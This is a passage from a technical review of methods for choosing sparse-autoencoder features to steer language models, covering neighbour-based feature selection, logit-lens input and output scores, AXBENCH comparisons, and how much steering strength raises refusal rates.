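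Liu and colleagues also compared each feature's decoder direction with a probe direction trained on the same activations. The cosine similarity fell quickly with rank, though a few low-ranked features were still close to the probe. They attribute these features to feature splitting and suspect they would steer the model effectively. But similarity to a probe is little evidence of a feature's effect if the probe itself hardly steers the model, as in two of the three Gemma 2 tasks.

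Their own method, neighbour integrated feature selection, uses the similarity between features and needs no probe:

1. Rank the features with any of the four rules. To select k features, take the top 2k as a pool.
2. Go down the ranking. Keep each feature as a core feature and add its nearest neighbours in the pool, those with the most similar decoder directions.
3. Stop when core features and neighbours together number k.
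4. Multiply each neighbour's weight by its highest cosine similarity to a core feature, so that distant neighbours count for less.

This improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and rule, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points. Half the gains were below about 1.2 points. In Gemma 3 12B, the average success rate improved in 11 of 12 combinations. The method adds a setting to tune, the number of neighbours, which the team chose separately for each task.

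The neighbours can't repair a bad ranking. These are the top five features by mean difference for toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, according to their automatic descriptions:

| Rank | Description | One of its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creativity and personal expression in art and design | Emoticons and expressions of emotion |
| 2 | Differing perspectives and values in relationships | Women's health issues in the workplace |
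| 3 | Medical test results | Punctuation that marks pauses or changes in tone |
| 4 | Strong frustration or anger | Profanity and strong negative emotions |
| 5 | Vulgar sexual expressions | Profanity and strong negative emotions |

Only the fourth and fifth features seem to have much to do with toxicity. The descriptions may be wrong, but we would also expect this list if the mean difference favours features with large activations.

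### Input scores and output scores

A quick test of each feature's effect could filter out features that only detect the concept. Arad and colleagues use one that needs neither labels nor a probe. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. This technique, the logit lens, gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most.

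The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are in this list. It is high for a feature that fires on the same words that it seems to promote. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the feature a lot. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list and compute

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where p is the token's probability, r its rank and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature strengthened minus P without. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The hair feature, which does steer the model, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

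To see where each kind occurs, the team sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were mostly high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, output scores were mostly high and input scores were close to zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both. A search using labelled examples will therefore mostly find word detectors in an early layer, and is more likely to miss features like the hair feature in a late one.

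Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. Without a filter, the generated texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5–0.6 listed tokens. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this average to 1.1–1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no difference. But this measure counts the same tokens that the output score uses, so some improvement was almost certain.

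The AXBENCH benchmark is a more independent test, because it judges the generated text in its own way. These are the steering scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as the benchmark reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
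| Difference-of-means vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report an improvement of two to three times, but some of it was present before filtering. In their own runs, filtering raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31. Each concept in the benchmark comes with one feature, so if filtering out a feature also drops its concept, the filtered average covers fewer and probably easier concepts than the other methods' averages. Asking the model directly still worked about twice as well.

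The output score also depends on the logit lens, so it suits concepts that come with typical words, such as hair. A feature that makes the model more cautious or changes the structure of its argument may not promote any particular tokens, so it could get a low score despite having a large effect.

### How much steering does a feature need?

*Look Before You Steer* combines a probe-free ranking with an output test. It takes the 300 features with the largest frequency differences and removes those that, when strengthened, barely change the next-token probabilities. This left between 75 and 300 features, depending on the model and layer. Unlike the output score, which counts only a rise in the probabilities of expected words, the filter counts any change in the probabilities.

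The study then tests each feature at eight steering strengths, from 0.25 to 20, to find the smallest that raises the share of refusals on 100 safety-related prompts by ten percentage points. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features reached this threshold, most of them at a strength between 2 and 5. In layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, only 54 of 100 did.

Most of the selected features can therefore increase refusals, but we don't know how many random features would do the same. A strong push in almost any direction might disturb the model enough to change its answers. The refusal measure is also rough, because it relies on matching phrases such as "I cannot" and found only 57.5% of the refusals in a sample.

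*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested features in an image generator that were chosen partly by their standardised differences on contrastive pairs of prompts. These features changed the generator's output more effectively than an equal number of random features.

*Look Before You Steer* mainly tests whether one can tell from the decoder alone which features need less steering. For each feature, it averages the cosine similarity with the 50 nearest decoder directions. Features with closer neighbours tended to need less steering. The rank correlation between closeness and the required strength was −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the clearest case, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-8B, it was close to zero among the features that reached the threshold.

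Even in Gemma 2, the geometry predicts only how the features rank, so it can help someone decide which to try first but not how strongly to steer. A regression on closeness and two related measures explained less than 7% of the variation in the logarithm of the required strength. The study covers only refusals, so the pattern may not hold for other behaviours.

The likely reason for the correlation also makes a successful test harder to interpret. Adding one feature's direction pushes the activations partly along the directions of its neighbours. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as those of features that were hard to steer, so some of the effect may come from the neighbours. Zero-ablation has the same problem because it subtracts the same direction. A successful edit of one feature can therefore reflect what the model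 does with a group of similar features.
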